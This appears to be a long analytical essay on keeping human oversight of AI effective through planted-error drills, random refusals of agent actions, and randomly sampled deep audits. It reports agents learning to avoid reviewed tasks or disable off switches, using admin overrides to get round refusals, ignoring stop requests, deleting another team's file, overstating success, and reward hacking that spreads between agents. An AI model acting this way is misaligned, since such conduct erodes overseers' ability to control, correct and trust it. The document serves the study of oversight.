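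Warning reviewers about errors would take less effort than planting them. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, 93% of people told about possible errors later said they had noticed some, compared with 82% of those not told. But such reports are weak evidence that people caught the errors, and most of Bahner's students who had only been warned overlooked the first missed alarm. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of such studies, concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, even in experts. Reichenbach's results are consistent with this, since two students still accepted the wrong diagnosis after encountering an earlier one, but the results suggest that experiencing a failure can greatly reduce the problem.

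### The same wrong mark from a teacher or an AI

A reviewer may miss a planted error because she trusts the AI or because she would have missed it anyway. An experiment with Greek teachers separated the two explanations. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed the teachers a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong mark, telling some that a person had given the mark and others that an AI had. They also varied whether the mark was too harsh or too lenient.

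According to Silicon Canals, 1,339 teachers took part, and the error was visible on the screen. In the harsh version, the student got five points for work that the exercise's own scoring added up to eight. A teacher could therefore correct the mark by adding up the points, whatever she thought of AI.

Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that teachers were equally willing to correct a lenient mark whether they thought it came from an AI or a colleague. But they were much less likely to correct a harsh mark if they thought an AI had given it. This made the study's measure of unfair grading 22% worse. For example, if teachers left a student one point short on average when they thought the mark came from a colleague, they would leave the student about 1.2 points short when they thought it came from an AI.

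Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge the AI's harsh mark. An employer might have chosen these same people to supervise the AI. However, no real student's grade was at stake, and teachers may read more carefully when a student or parent could complain.

The method would improve a reliance drill. An employer could show the same faulty draft to two random groups of reviewers, telling one group that an AI wrote it and the other that a colleague did. If both groups missed the fault equally often, the problem would be skill or attention, and teaching people to distrust AI would do little good. The experiment also shows why planted errors should include marks that are too harsh as well as too lenient, since a test with only lenient marks would have found no deference to AI.

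### After someone fails

Many companies send their staff fake scam emails to see who clicks on them, and Hunter and colleagues treat these phishing simulations as a model for reliance drills. Large companies often run them in-house, while smaller ones hire specialists who report the results. Some train the people who fail.

Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2022), in *Phishing in organizations*, and Ho and colleagues (2025) found little or no benefit from the training. This is a serious problem for the last step of a reliance drill, which assumes that a warning or a course will make people more careful.

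Reliance drills might work somewhat better than phishing drills. Spotting scams distracts most people from their work, whereas a doctor who reads a draft is doing her job and may pay more attention to a mistake. Reichenbach's students also became more careful after a single failure. But they supervised one system briefly in a laboratory, and the phishing studies are closer to ordinary office life.

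The test results can be useful even if training doesn't work. If a hospital learns that its doctors miss 30% of altered drafts, it could give them fewer emails to check or have a second person read the riskiest ones. Both changes reduce the hospital's dependence on one person's attention. They would also be fairer than repeatedly warning individuals, since a few missed tests are weak evidence about any one doctor.

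### Errors that escape and good advice refused

The most obvious danger is that a planted error reaches a patient. Suppose 100 doctors each send 50 emails a day for 220 days a year. If one draft in a thousand were altered, they would receive 1,100 altered drafts a year. If they missed 30% of these, only the software's block would stop those 330 from being sent. A block that failed one time in a thousand would let an altered email through about every three years. The block also couldn't stop a doctor who read the draft and then phoned the patient with the false advice.

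The hospital can reduce this risk by planting only errors that it could correct before they did serious harm, and by telling the doctor about the error as soon as she tries to send the draft, which also keeps her from learning a false medical fact. But with these precautions, the hospital can't test whether doctors would catch the most dangerous errors.

Hunter and colleagues rule out live tests in nuclear command, where no precaution would make it safe to mislead an operator. For other military operators who use AI to detect threats, they suggest exercises in a separate training environment, long enough for people to get bored before an error appears. The operators would know they were in training, but anything more realistic would be hard to defend after the false missile warnings described earlier.

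Planted errors can also make people distrust good advice, which some already trust too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that radiologists gave AI predictions less weight than they deserved, so seeing the predictions didn't improve their performance on average. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people in an online fact-checking experiment also gave AI predictions too little weight, and that they made less effort when the AI was confident. A reviewer can therefore underweight the AI's advice while also paying too little attention to the case.

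Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in 500 ordinary drafts contains a serious error, and that the tests raise the share of these errors a doctor catches from 70% to 85%. At 50 emails a day, she would catch about one more serious error every 67 working days. If the tests also led her to rewrite 2% more of the good drafts, she would do about one needless rewrite a day. At three minutes per rewrite, that is more than three hours of work for each extra error caught. This may be worthwhile if the error could have killed someone, but not if it would only have confused a patient.

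The hospital can't tell which of these applies unless it counts the good drafts that doctors reject. It could also include some drafts that look surprising but are correct, and check whether doctors accept them. Hunter and colleagues recommend explaining after each drill that AI can make mistakes but can also spot things a doctor would overlook. That seems sensible, but an explanation is unlikely to correct the problem if the drills only reward rejection.

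People may also resent being tricked. Hunter and colleagues worry that staff will become anxious if they might be tested at any moment, and suggest monitoring morale. Blame is a more basic source of resentment. The EDPS warns employers not to make the reviewer a scapegoat for a badly designed system, and a record of failed tests would make scapegoating easier. Reporting results only for groups would remove much of the threat, and individual scores based on 11 tests a year are of little use anyway.

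### Why better AI makes attention more expensive

If AI systems make fewer mistakes, reviewers have less reason to look for them. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. An organisation might then prefer to trust the AI completely, delay using it, or choose a worse one that keeps its staff engaged.

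A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose a reviewer reads *N* drafts a month, and reading them carefully costs her effort worth *c*. Her employer can't see whether she reads them, so it pays her a bonus *B* for every month in which no serious error gets through. Careful reading catches every error and skimming catches none. If a share *e* of drafts contains a serious error, careful reading is worth her while only if

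*B* ≥ *c* / [1 − (1 − *e*)^*N*].

The term in square brackets is the chance of at least one error during the month. With 1,000 drafts, £100 worth of effort and an error in one draft per thousand, that chance is 63%, so the bonus has to be about £160. If the AI improves to one error per 10,000 drafts, the chance falls to under 10% and the bonus has to rise to about £1,050. A careful reviewer would earn it every month, including the nine in ten months with no errors.

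Planted errors could keep this cost down. Suppose the employer plants an error in one draft in every thousand and pays the bonus only if the reviewer catches the planted errors as well as the real ones. A reviewer who skims would then lose the bonus in about two-thirds of months, even if the AI made only one error in 10,000 drafts. A bonus of about £150 would be enough, and it would hardly have to rise if the AI improved.

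For the reviewer, getting deliberately wrong advice is much like working with a less reliable AI, but the employer knows which drafts it has altered and can stop them from going out. This partly answers Bainbridge's objection to making a machine fail more often, though the reviewer may still come to trust the AI less.

The model makes the scheme look easier than it would be. A careful reviewer who catches 90% of errors would still lose her bonus about one month in ten. She could protect it by rejecting every doubtful draft, unless the employer also counted the good drafts she rejected. If her manager rewards speed, as Gaube and colleagues say some productivity targets do, she may lose more by reading carefully than she gains from the bonus.

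Wharton recommends making AI predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know when to check it. A hospital might let the AI confirm appointments by itself and have doctors read only the emails about symptoms or drugs. Each doctor would have fewer drafts to read, and a larger share of them would contain real errors. If a doctor read 100 drafts a month, one altered draft would be 1% of her reading, ten times the share in Hunter's example with the same number of tests.

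## Rejecting an AI agent's actions at random

Refusing an AI agent's action can cause more disruption than correcting a draft email. A doctor who catches a planted error in a draft can rewrite the email without involving anyone else. When an agent's action is refused, the agent has to stop or find another way to do the job, and someone may be waiting for the result. Planted errors don't test what happens after a refusal, because the exercise ends as soon as the reviewer catches the error.

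An organisation could test its veto by refusing a small random share of the agent's acceptable actions. For example, a coding agent asks to install a software package, and the engineer supervising it approves. The approval system then randomly changes one in 1,000 of her approvals to a refusal. When this happens, the agent gets the same message as after any other refusal, and it and the people who depend on its work have to manage without the package. The share of actions refused in this way is *r*.

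### How close published proposals come

Nobody seems to have published a proposal to reject AI agents' actions at random. The closest is the "random" stop in SAS's *The need for AI safeguards with human in the loop systems* (2025), a software company's blog post. It pauses randomly chosen runs so that a person can check the agent's work. If the work is sound, the run presumably continues, so nobody has to deal with a refusal. Mitchell and colleagues list many ways to keep overseers capable, but refusing sound actions isn't one of them. They do suggest giving the agent an impossible task, such as summarising a deleted file, to see whether it admits that it can't.

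Random refusal is therefore best treated as a limiting case, in which the overseer refuses an action without judging it. Google's planned outages of Chubby, which turn away valid requests, are the closest practical example.

Rejecting an agent's actions at random tests whether the software blocks the action, whether the agent accepts the refusal, and whether there is another way to get the work done. It also gets the engineer used to saying no, but only if she has to deliver the refusal and deal with the complaints herself instead of having the software do it. In either case, the exercise doesn't test whether she can spot a bad action.

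Random refusals are also a good test of appeals. Every refused action was acceptable, so every appeal should succeed. If users appeal against 40 random refusals and the appeals team rejects ten, it was wrong a quarter of the time. This error rate is harder to measure with ordinary refusals, because people may disagree about which of them were right.

Some companies already run an unplanned version of this exercise. In a test on 10,000 real actions, Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. At that rate, a session with 100 harmless actions has about a one-in-three chance of at least one mistaken block. The agent sees the block as the result of its command, with an instruction to find a safer approach and not try to bypass the block. Anthropic reports that Claude has to retry only once after a mistaken block and usually finds an alternative.

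A company could learn a lot from the classifier's mistaken refusals before it adds deliberate ones. But these mistakes probably fall mostly on actions that look dangerous, which often have milder alternatives. Random rejections would also block ordinary actions, such as running a project's tests, for which there may be no prepared fallback.

### Why random refusals don't deter

Suppose an agent, or the person directing it, gains *G* from a sound action and *B* from a bad action that goes through. The reviewer catches a bad action with probability *p*, in which case the agent or person loses *F* instead. On average, a bad action is worth (1 − *p*)*B* − *pF*, as in the deterrence condition for tax audits.

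Now add a lottery before the review, which refuses a share *r* of all proposals before anyone looks at them. The lottery imposes no penalty, so the two actions are worth

sound action: (1 − *r*)*G*

bad action: (1 − *r*)[(1 − *p*)*B* − *pF*].

Both values shrink by the same factor, so the better action stays better. For example, let *G* be 1, *B* be 3, *F* be 4 and *p* be 20%. Without the lottery, the sound action is worth 1 and the bad one 1.6. If the lottery refuses 10% of proposals, they are worth 0.9 and 1.44.

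The lottery deters bad actions slightly if it comes after the review and applies only to approved actions. It then reduces the expected gain from a bad action but not the expected penalty, so the bad action is worth (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*)*B* − *pF*, or 1.36 in the example. But about 43% of approved actions would have to be rejected at random before the sound action became the better choice. Raising the reviewer's hit rate from 20% to 29% would achieve the same without rejecting any sound actions.

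Random rejection stops a few bad actions by luck, but if the agent is allowed to try again, most of those will go through on the second attempt.

### What a refusal by lottery proves

Random refusals might still deter indirectly, by giving the overseer a reputation for refusing. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) models how such a reputation works. In the model, a chain store faces a series of possible rivals. Each decides in turn whether to enter the market, and if it does, the chain either fights it, for example with a price war, or gives in. Fighting costs an ordinary chain more than giving in, but the rivals think there is a small chance that this chain is "strong", meaning that it prefers to fight.

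If everyone knew that the chain was ordinary, or "weak", it couldn't deter any rival. It would have no reason to fight the last rival, because there would be no others left to deter. The last rival would therefore enter whatever had happened before, which makes it pointless to fight the second-last one, and so on back to the first.

A little doubt about whether the chain is strong or weak changes this. Giving in once would show that the chain was weak and invite every later rival to enter, so even a weak chain fights until near the end. Suppose a rival gains *b* if the chain gives in and loses 1 − *b* if the chain fights. With *n* rivals left, the next one stays out if it thinks the chain has more than a *b*ⁿ chance of being strong. If *b* is ½, then *b*¹⁰ is 1/1,024, so a one-in-1,000 chance is enough to keep rivals out until about ten are left.

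Fighting doesn't always improve the chain's reputation, however. Let *s* be the chance that rivals give to the chain being strong, and *w* the chance that a weak chain would fight. A strong chain always fights, so after seeing a fight, rivals should revise *s* to

*s* / [*s* + (1 − *s*)*w*].

If a weak chain would certainly fight too, *w* is 1 and the estimate stays at *s*.

Refusals that everyone knows to be random show that a refusal takes effect, which is useful, but they don't show that the overseer would be willing to refuse an action when it mattered. If the software carries out these refusals no matter who is in charge, a timid overseer will produce as many as a firm one.

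Random rejections are better evidence that an overseer is firm if she has to carry them out herself and could quietly skip one. Suppose people think she is as likely to be timid as firm, and that a timid overseer would skip half of the hard refusals, meaning those that cost a lot of money or cause an argument. If she carries out three hard refusals in a row, the chance that she is firm rises from 50% to 89%. Three easy refusals, which even a timid overseer would carry out, leave it at 50%. A lottery that selects only easy refusals therefore does the least for her reputation. Even hard refusals are imperfect evidence, because someone who can reject an action when a lottery selects it may still be afraid to make an unpopular decision of her own.

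In Kreps and Wilson's model, a reputation also doesn't fade through disuse. When a rival stays out, the others learn nothing that would change their beliefs. The model therefore gives no reason to keep refreshing a reputation that nobody is challenging. Real organisations may have a reason to do so, because overseers leave and people forget, but the model doesn't include these effects.

### What refusals teach a learning system

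Random refusals could also teach an agent to avoid review. Suppose it receives a reward of 1 for completing a reviewed task and 0.7 for an unreviewed one, but the overseer refuses the reviewed task 40% of the time, leaving the agent with no reward. The reviewed task then yields 0.6 on average, so an agent that maximises its average reward will choose the unreviewed one, even if it has no dislike of oversight.

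The agent switches when *r* is above 30%. If the overseer refused only 1% of reviewed tasks, the agent would switch only for an alternative worth more than 0.99. Software often offers such alternatives, because there are two ways to get almost the same result, such as running a command directly or putting it in a script that nobody reviews.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot with the same problem. The robot gets a reward of 1 for carrying boxes in from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside. Working outside therefore yields only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors. Orseau and Armstrong wanted it to learn to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again, which they called safe interruptibility.

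Whether an agent has this property depends on how it learns. Two common methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep a table of values *Q*(*s*, *a*), which estimate how much reward will follow from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step, they move the estimate towards the reward just received plus the value of the next situation, *s′*, multiplied by a discount factor *γ*. They differ in how they value the next situation:

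- Q-learning uses the highest *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) among all the actions available there.
- Sarsa uses *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) for the action that actually follows.

Suppose the agent in the example above first chooses between a reviewed and an unreviewed queue, then does the task, with *γ* = 1 for simplicity. When the overseer refuses, the software forces the agent to stop and records "stop", worth 0, as its action. Q-learning assigns the reviewed queue the value of the best action available there, 1, so the agent still chooses it over the unreviewed queue, which is worth 0.7. Sarsa averages over the actions recorded, including forced stops, so it assigns the reviewed queue a value of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, and the agent switches to the unreviewed one.

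Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible if, among other conditions, the agent keeps trying every action in every situation. Sarsa is not safely interruptible, but they fixed it by updating the table with the action the agent would have chosen instead of the one forced on it. They left open whether a similar fix exists for policy-search methods, which adjust the agent's behaviour directly to earn more reward.

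The result for Q-learning also depends on how the software records a refusal. If the software records that the agent attempted the task and earned nothing, Q-learning treats the refusal as bad luck in the task, values the task at 0.6, and leaves the reviewed queue as well. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, point out that a designer can sometimes choose between these two ways of treating an intervention.

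They also tested four learning methods in small simulated worlds. In one, a supervisor might stop the agent from reaching its goal unless the agent first disabled its off switch. Q-learning and a version of Sarsa that learns from the agent's intended action left the switch alone. Ordinary Sarsa learned to disable it, and so did an evolution strategy, which tries variations in behaviour and favours those that receive the most reward.

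Ignoring interference isn't always good, though. In another world, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its moves then became random and it had trouble reaching its goal. The two methods that had left the off switch alone drank the whisky, and the two that had disabled the switch avoided it. An agent that learns to ignore refusals may therefore fail to notice that it is damaging itself.

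In a third environment, the supervisor checked the agent's behaviour in a simulation before letting it do the real task. The evolution strategy found a more worrying solution, which was to behave well in the simulation and exploit a flaw in the real task. Q-learning tried to exploit the flaw in both, so the supervisor kept catching it. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning may be preferable here despite getting less reward, because it makes the flaw obvious. A learner that simply maximises reward adapts to whatever triggers a refusal. Nothing in the agent's behaviour triggers a random refusal, so such a learner can only avoid the places where random refusals happen.

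### How today's agents react

The proofs about Q-learning and Sarsa concern small tables of values. Developers usually train language models by adjusting their behaviour towards higher reward, which is closer to the policy search that Orseau and Armstrong left open. A language-model agent also usually receives a refusal as the result of its command, so the refusal looks like part of the task. This suggests that an agent trained on records full of random refusals would learn to avoid them where it could, but no experiments seem to have tested this.

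Developers could exclude sessions with random refusals from the training data, but Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted records is likely to introduce a bias of its own. For example, if 1% of actions are refused at random, about 90% of ten-action tasks but only 13% of 200-action tasks will have no refusals, so the remaining data would contain too few long tasks.

Even without further training, a refusal can change what an agent does for the rest of a session. Some agents accept it. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), researchers asked agents to check the free disk space on a server that displayed a notice denying them access. Claude Code stopped even when its instructions said that the owner had authorised the check, because it gave the notice more authority. The check was harmless, so the denial was much like a random refusal.

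Other agents keep trying blocked actions. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), the small model Qwen3.5-2B made 271 blocked attempts at 141 forbidden actions when the software gave no reason for blocking them. With a reason, it made 144 attempts at 104 actions. Across all five models tested, giving a reason raised the share of blocked actions that agents corrected, for example by getting a missing confirmation, from 5.5% to 9.1%. *AgentLTL* (2026) found far fewer repeats. After a warning, models repeated the blocked call between 0.16% and 4.08% of the time, depending on the kind of rule. But it counted only repeats of essentially the same call on the next turn, and every model had received a warning.

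These results are a reason to explain ordinary refusals, but a random refusal has no fault to explain. If the software invented a reason, the agent would try to fix a problem that doesn't exist. The software could truthfully tell the agent that the refusal stands for now and that it should look for another permitted way or ask a person.

An agent that doesn't give up can waste a lot of work. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) gave coding agents obstacles they couldn't get past. After the agents had seen enough evidence to know this, they made another 39 tool calls on average, and 34% of runs continued to the limit of 80 steps. A tool for handing the problem to a person helped considerably, but it also led agents to hand over faults they could have fixed.

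An agent may also get round a refusal by using higher privileges than the job needs. In an example from *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), a user asked an agent to correct an article's publication time. The ordinary tool was temporarily unavailable and returned an instruction to retry in two minutes, but the agent used an administrator's override instead. This resembles the move to the unreviewed task, except that the agent switched after one failure and without training. The researchers changed the behaviour with training, so a random refusal that exposed it would be well worth the interruption.

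The agent also needs to know that a refusal is genuine. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted requests to stop into records of unfinished tasks and gave the records to seven models. When the models could check the sender's signature, they failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. Without this check, one model failed to comply in 47.5% of cases on one set. But an agent that obeys every request is easy to sabotage. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 unauthorised requests that the researchers had hidden in data such as code files. If random refusals arrive as unsigned messages, the tester can't tell whether an agent that ignores one is stubborn or sensibly suspicious.

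*The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that nobody can guarantee from inside an AI agent that it will stop, and that regulators should rely on outside gates and permissions. Randomly refusing an action at such a gate shows whether the gate blocks the action, even if the agent doesn't cooperate.

### Lost work and innocent people

How much the exercise disrupts work depends on how many refusals the organisation needs. If a fallback fails one time in 20, it takes 59 refusals to have a 95% chance of seeing it fail at least once. When *r* is 0.1%, that requires about 59,000 acceptable actions. Raising *r* to 1% cuts this to 5,900, but it also raises the chance of at least one random refusal in a 200-action task from 18% to 87%.

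Users annoyed by random rejections can switch to an unreviewed channel much faster than an agent can learn to. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Gusto, one of its customers, adopted the automatic classifier because tiresome prompts were pushing its engineers towards that mode. Random rejections are meant to maintain oversight, but they would reduce it if they drove more users to bypass the checks.

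A refusal can also be dangerous in itself, for example if it blocks an urgent security update or stops an agent halfway through moving a database. The organisation has to exempt such actions from random rejection, so it never tests some of the refusals with the worst consequences.

Random rejections are harder to justify when the decisions are about people. A random tax audit takes up an honest person's time, but a random refusal of a benefit claim denies an eligible claimant money that she may need that day, and she may not know that she can appeal. The organisation could instead test its appeals procedure with invented applicants. For actions that affect only its own staff, it could reverse each random refusal automatically after an hour and count how many people appealed before then.

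An organisation that rejects an agent's actions at random should announce the practice in advance but keep secret which rejections are random until the exercise is over. If the refusal message said that the rejection was random, the agent could wait for it to be reversed, and nobody would find out whether the fallback worked. If the organisation never revealed which rejections were random, an engineer might spend a day looking for a rule against an acceptable command.

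Even with an announcement, random refusals can make real ones less believable. Suppose one action in 10,000 is bad, the reviewer catches half of these, and *r* is 0.1%. A million actions would then produce about 50 real refusals and 1,000 random ones, so anyone who met a refusal could be about 95% sure that nothing was wrong. An engineer who knew this might reasonably start trying to get round every refusal. The organisation can forbid this and treat every workaround as if the refusal had been real, but it can't make refusals more informative without making the random ones rarer.

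If a small team lowered *r*, the rate of random refusals, to one in 20,000, about half of all refusals would be real. But the team would need about 1.2 million actions to get the 59 random refusals required to test the fallback, and it will never have that many. It would learn more from refusing everything the agent proposes for one announced hour.

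## Auditing a random few AI actions in depth

To find out whether an AI agent's work is any good, an overseer can let it work normally, pick a few of its actions at random, and spend hours examining each one. Randomly refusing actions shows only what happens after a refusal. The overseer can also use the findings to train the agent. In 2015 and 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that a tiny number of such reviews could then shape everything the agent does.

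### Training on the few that are drawn

Christiano called the idea counterfactual oversight. His Arbital post *Human in counterfactual loop* describes a system that flips a biased coin whenever it needs a person's opinion. The coin might come up heads once in 100,000 flips, and then a person reviews the decision, possibly long after the system has acted. However the coin lands, the system acts on its prediction of what the person would say if asked.

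Suppose 1,000 warehouse robots each make 300 decisions a day, and their supervisor reviews about three of those 300,000 decisions. The supervisor could spend hours on a choice that took a robot a second. Christiano gave two reasons for not reducing the reviews to zero: the system needs some real opinions to learn from, and a person consulted once a century may forget what the job is.

Pooling the decisions of many machines keeps the supervisor busy but gives her little practice at finding faults. If 0.8% of the decisions are bad, she will see about five of those in a working year. Given the prevalence effect, she may well miss some of them, so her employer would still need to inject tests.

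Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, another of Christiano's posts, compares the idea with ordinary machine learning. Developers usually train a system on a set of examples and then release it, and it may behave differently on cases unlike those examples. Under counterfactual oversight, the lottery takes place after the system decides, so any decision can become a training example. If the system can't predict which decisions will be drawn, it can't behave well on only those.

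The audit rate can be very low because the agent gains nothing from unaudited actions, unlike a tax cheat, who keeps the money whenever there is no audit. Let *q* be the chance of an audit and *R* the auditor's rating of an action. If ratings are the agent's only reward, an action earns *q* × *R* on average. Halving *q* halves the average reward for every action, so the action with the highest rating still earns the agent the most.

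Developers often also reward agents for passing automatic checks, which can make cheating worthwhile again. Suppose an agent earns one point for passing a test, and cheating raises its chance of passing from 40% to 100%. Cheating then gains it 0.6 points on average. If auditors examine one action in 100 and always catch a cheat, the penalty must be more than 60 points to deter cheating. If they examine only one in 100,000, it must be more than 60,000 points.

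Christiano's argument also requires that the agent can't predict which actions will be audited. Selecting them after the agent has acted helps, because there is nothing to detect while it is working. Evaluation awareness is also less of a problem, since the audited actions are real work. But an agent could still learn, for example, that auditors always skip the longest jobs.

The auditor has to be competent as well. An agent trained on her ratings learns to do what she approves of, including bad actions she regularly overlooks. Christiano accepted this limit, writing that if the system predicts people well, its remaining failures are ones that would also have happened under human oversight.

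Finally, no single unaudited action can be allowed to do irreparable harm, because training changes only what the agent does later. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving, and an AI classifier rated 121 of them as irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people presumably post the worst cases, so they don't show how often this happens. But they suggest that reviewing some actions only after they happen would be too late.

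Fixing the audit rate in advance also prevents the auditor from stopping when faults become rare. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models the auditor as a player with her own incentives. Suppose she loses 1 point for each audit and gains 10 for each fault she catches. Auditing is worthwhile for her only if more than 10% of actions are faulty, so she stops when the agent improves, and the agent can then start misbehaving again. In this model, a harsher penalty for the agent leads to fewer audits in equilibrium and leaves the amount of misbehaviour unchanged. The researchers address this by adjusting both players' rewards throughout training, which cut false answers from a small coding model by up to 52%. A fixed lottery is simpler, but someone has to make sure that the auditor examines each case properly.

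### What a hundred audits can find

Let *f* be the share of actions that are faulty and *n* the number of audits. The chance that all *n* audited actions are sound is (1 − *f*)^*n*, so the chance of finding at least one fault is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

The security company Gray Swan tests how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In December 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gave rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The table shows the formula's results for these rates and for a much rarer fault.

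| Share of actions that are faulty | Chance that 100 perfect audits find a fault | Chance if the auditor catches half of faults | Perfect audits needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) | over 99.9% | 98% | 36 |
| 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) | 98% | 87% | 72 |
| 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 55% | 33% | 373 |
| One in a million | 0.01% | 0.005% | about 3 million |

A hundred audits are therefore plenty to catch an agent that cheats as often as Gemini 4 Neon, but have only slightly better than even odds of catching GPT-6.2 Astra. They are almost useless against a one-in-a-million fault, so an organisation worried about such a fault has to prevent it or search for it directly.

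Gray Swan's rates may not apply to an organisation's own work. They come from 25 scenarios, each repeated five times, and real jobs may offer more or fewer chances to cheat (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Rates in real work also vary a lot. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) used an AI judge to check 8,600 real coding sessions for agents that seriously overstated their success. The judge found this in 1.8% of sessions in a public collection, but in only 0.1% of those from Zhang's organisation, Transluce.

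If an auditor finds no faults in *n* audits, the fault rate *f* is probably below about 3/*n*. After 100 clean audits, the limit is about 3% with 95% confidence, because an agent with a 3% fault rate would pass all 100 only about 5% of the time. Higher confidence takes more audits, and *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) calculates that 99% confidence requires 90 clean audits for a limit of 5% and 459 for a limit of 1%. It also calculates that a fault that occurs 1% of the time has a 38% chance of not appearing in 96 audits.

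An auditor who catches a share *h* of faults finds them at a rate of *f* × *h*. If she catches half of them, 100 clean audits limit *f* to about 6%, and she needs about twice as many audits as a perfect auditor to have the same chance of finding a fault. This assumes that she has the same 50% chance of catching every fault. If she always notices deleted files but never invented figures, no number of audits will reveal the invented figures. Injected tests could expose this if they include both kinds of fault.

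### Faults that come in clusters

An agent might cheat only under a rare condition, such as an impossible deadline. Suppose 1% of its actions have such deadlines, and it cheats in 80% of those. It then cheats in 0.8% of all its actions, so a sample of 100 actions, each drawn independently at random, still has a 55% chance of including at least one case of cheating.

An auditor who saves effort by drawing actions in groups can miss cheating that is concentrated in a few places. Suppose every agent in 0.8% of a company's agent teams cheats all the time, and no agent in the other teams cheats. An auditor who picks ten teams and examines ten actions from each still does 100 audits, but has only about an 8% chance of finding a cheat. It would be better to examine one action from each of 100 teams. Timing can cause the same problem. If the impossible deadlines come only in December, audits from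 January to November won't find any cheating, however many there are.

There is good evidence that cheating spreads among agents that work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six models. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier work.

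Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents went on to cheat, so the rejection gave little protection. An auditor who finds a cheat should therefore examine the work of every agent that could have seen it, and probably remove the cheat from their shared records rather than just mark it as rejected. She should count these extra audits separately from the random ones, because they are targeted.

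### Inside a deep audit

One of Gray Swan's agents had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. According to Faisal, it deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. Suppose this had happened in a real company and the lottery had picked the job for an audit.

The auditor would start with the full record, including every command, every response and whatever reasoning the agent wrote down. The company would have to store this record where the agent can't alter it, along with a copy of the storage area from before the job. She would then restore that copy in an isolated environment and run the job again, perhaps ten times, because an agent doesn't always make the same choices. If the agent deletes the file in all ten runs, the problem is more predictable than if it does so only once.

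She would then check the result without relying on the agent's own account. Here she would measure the free space, and the job would pass. In other jobs this step would reveal the fault. Zhang describes an agent that deleted a software test it had failed to update, then said it had converted the tests.

Finally, she would trace the effects on everyone else by listing what the agent changed and asking who depended on it. She would learn only at this step that the other team had lost its file. A simpler audit that checked only whether the agent had followed its instructions would have missed this.

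An audit can also examine the people responsible for the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes this for AI companies, where staff may approve code and experiments they don't understand. Auditors would study a piece of work without telling the staff, then give them little time to prepare for a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, where they would have to explain the work without AI help. If they couldn't, the company would pause any release that depended on that work.

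The researchers calculate that if staff failed to understand 25% of the work, 17 random audits a quarter would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. At 5%, the chance would be only 58%. The proposal has not been tested in a trial, but it could still be a useful addition, because people who can't explain an agent's work are poorly placed to refuse it.

### What each audit costs

Published reviews of agents' work give a rough idea of how long an in-depth audit takes. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), which covers industrial tasks, reviewers took 8 to 12 minutes per record. In *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026), people checked whether 850 recordings of computer work matched particular instructions, averaging 15 minutes per recording.

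Longer records take much more time to review. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), the records of agents' failed searches averaged about 65,000 tokens, or roughly 49,000 words, which would take more than three hours to read. The researchers found this too slow, so people checked an AI model's suggestions of where the errors might be. Some teams also use several reviewers per case. In *OSReward* (2026), three people judged each record and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The whole project took about 800 hours.

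None of these figures includes re-running a job or tracing its effects on other teams, so a deep audit could easily take a working day. At that rate, the 373 audits needed for a 95% chance of catching GPT-6.2 Astra cheating would take one person about 20 months. The three million needed for the same chance of catching a one-in-a-million fault would take more than 13,000 years.

### Whether anyone can judge the work

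AI reviewers are the obvious way to reduce this burden. Lù and colleagues tested them on recordings of people using computers, some paired with the right instruction and others with a similar one that the recording didn't satisfy. In one mismatched pair, the instruction required a triangle in a logo, but the person drew a pentagon, and the later steps all looked fine. On the harder tasks, the best reviewer, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, rejected 90% of the mismatched recordings but accepted only 72% of the correctly matched ones.

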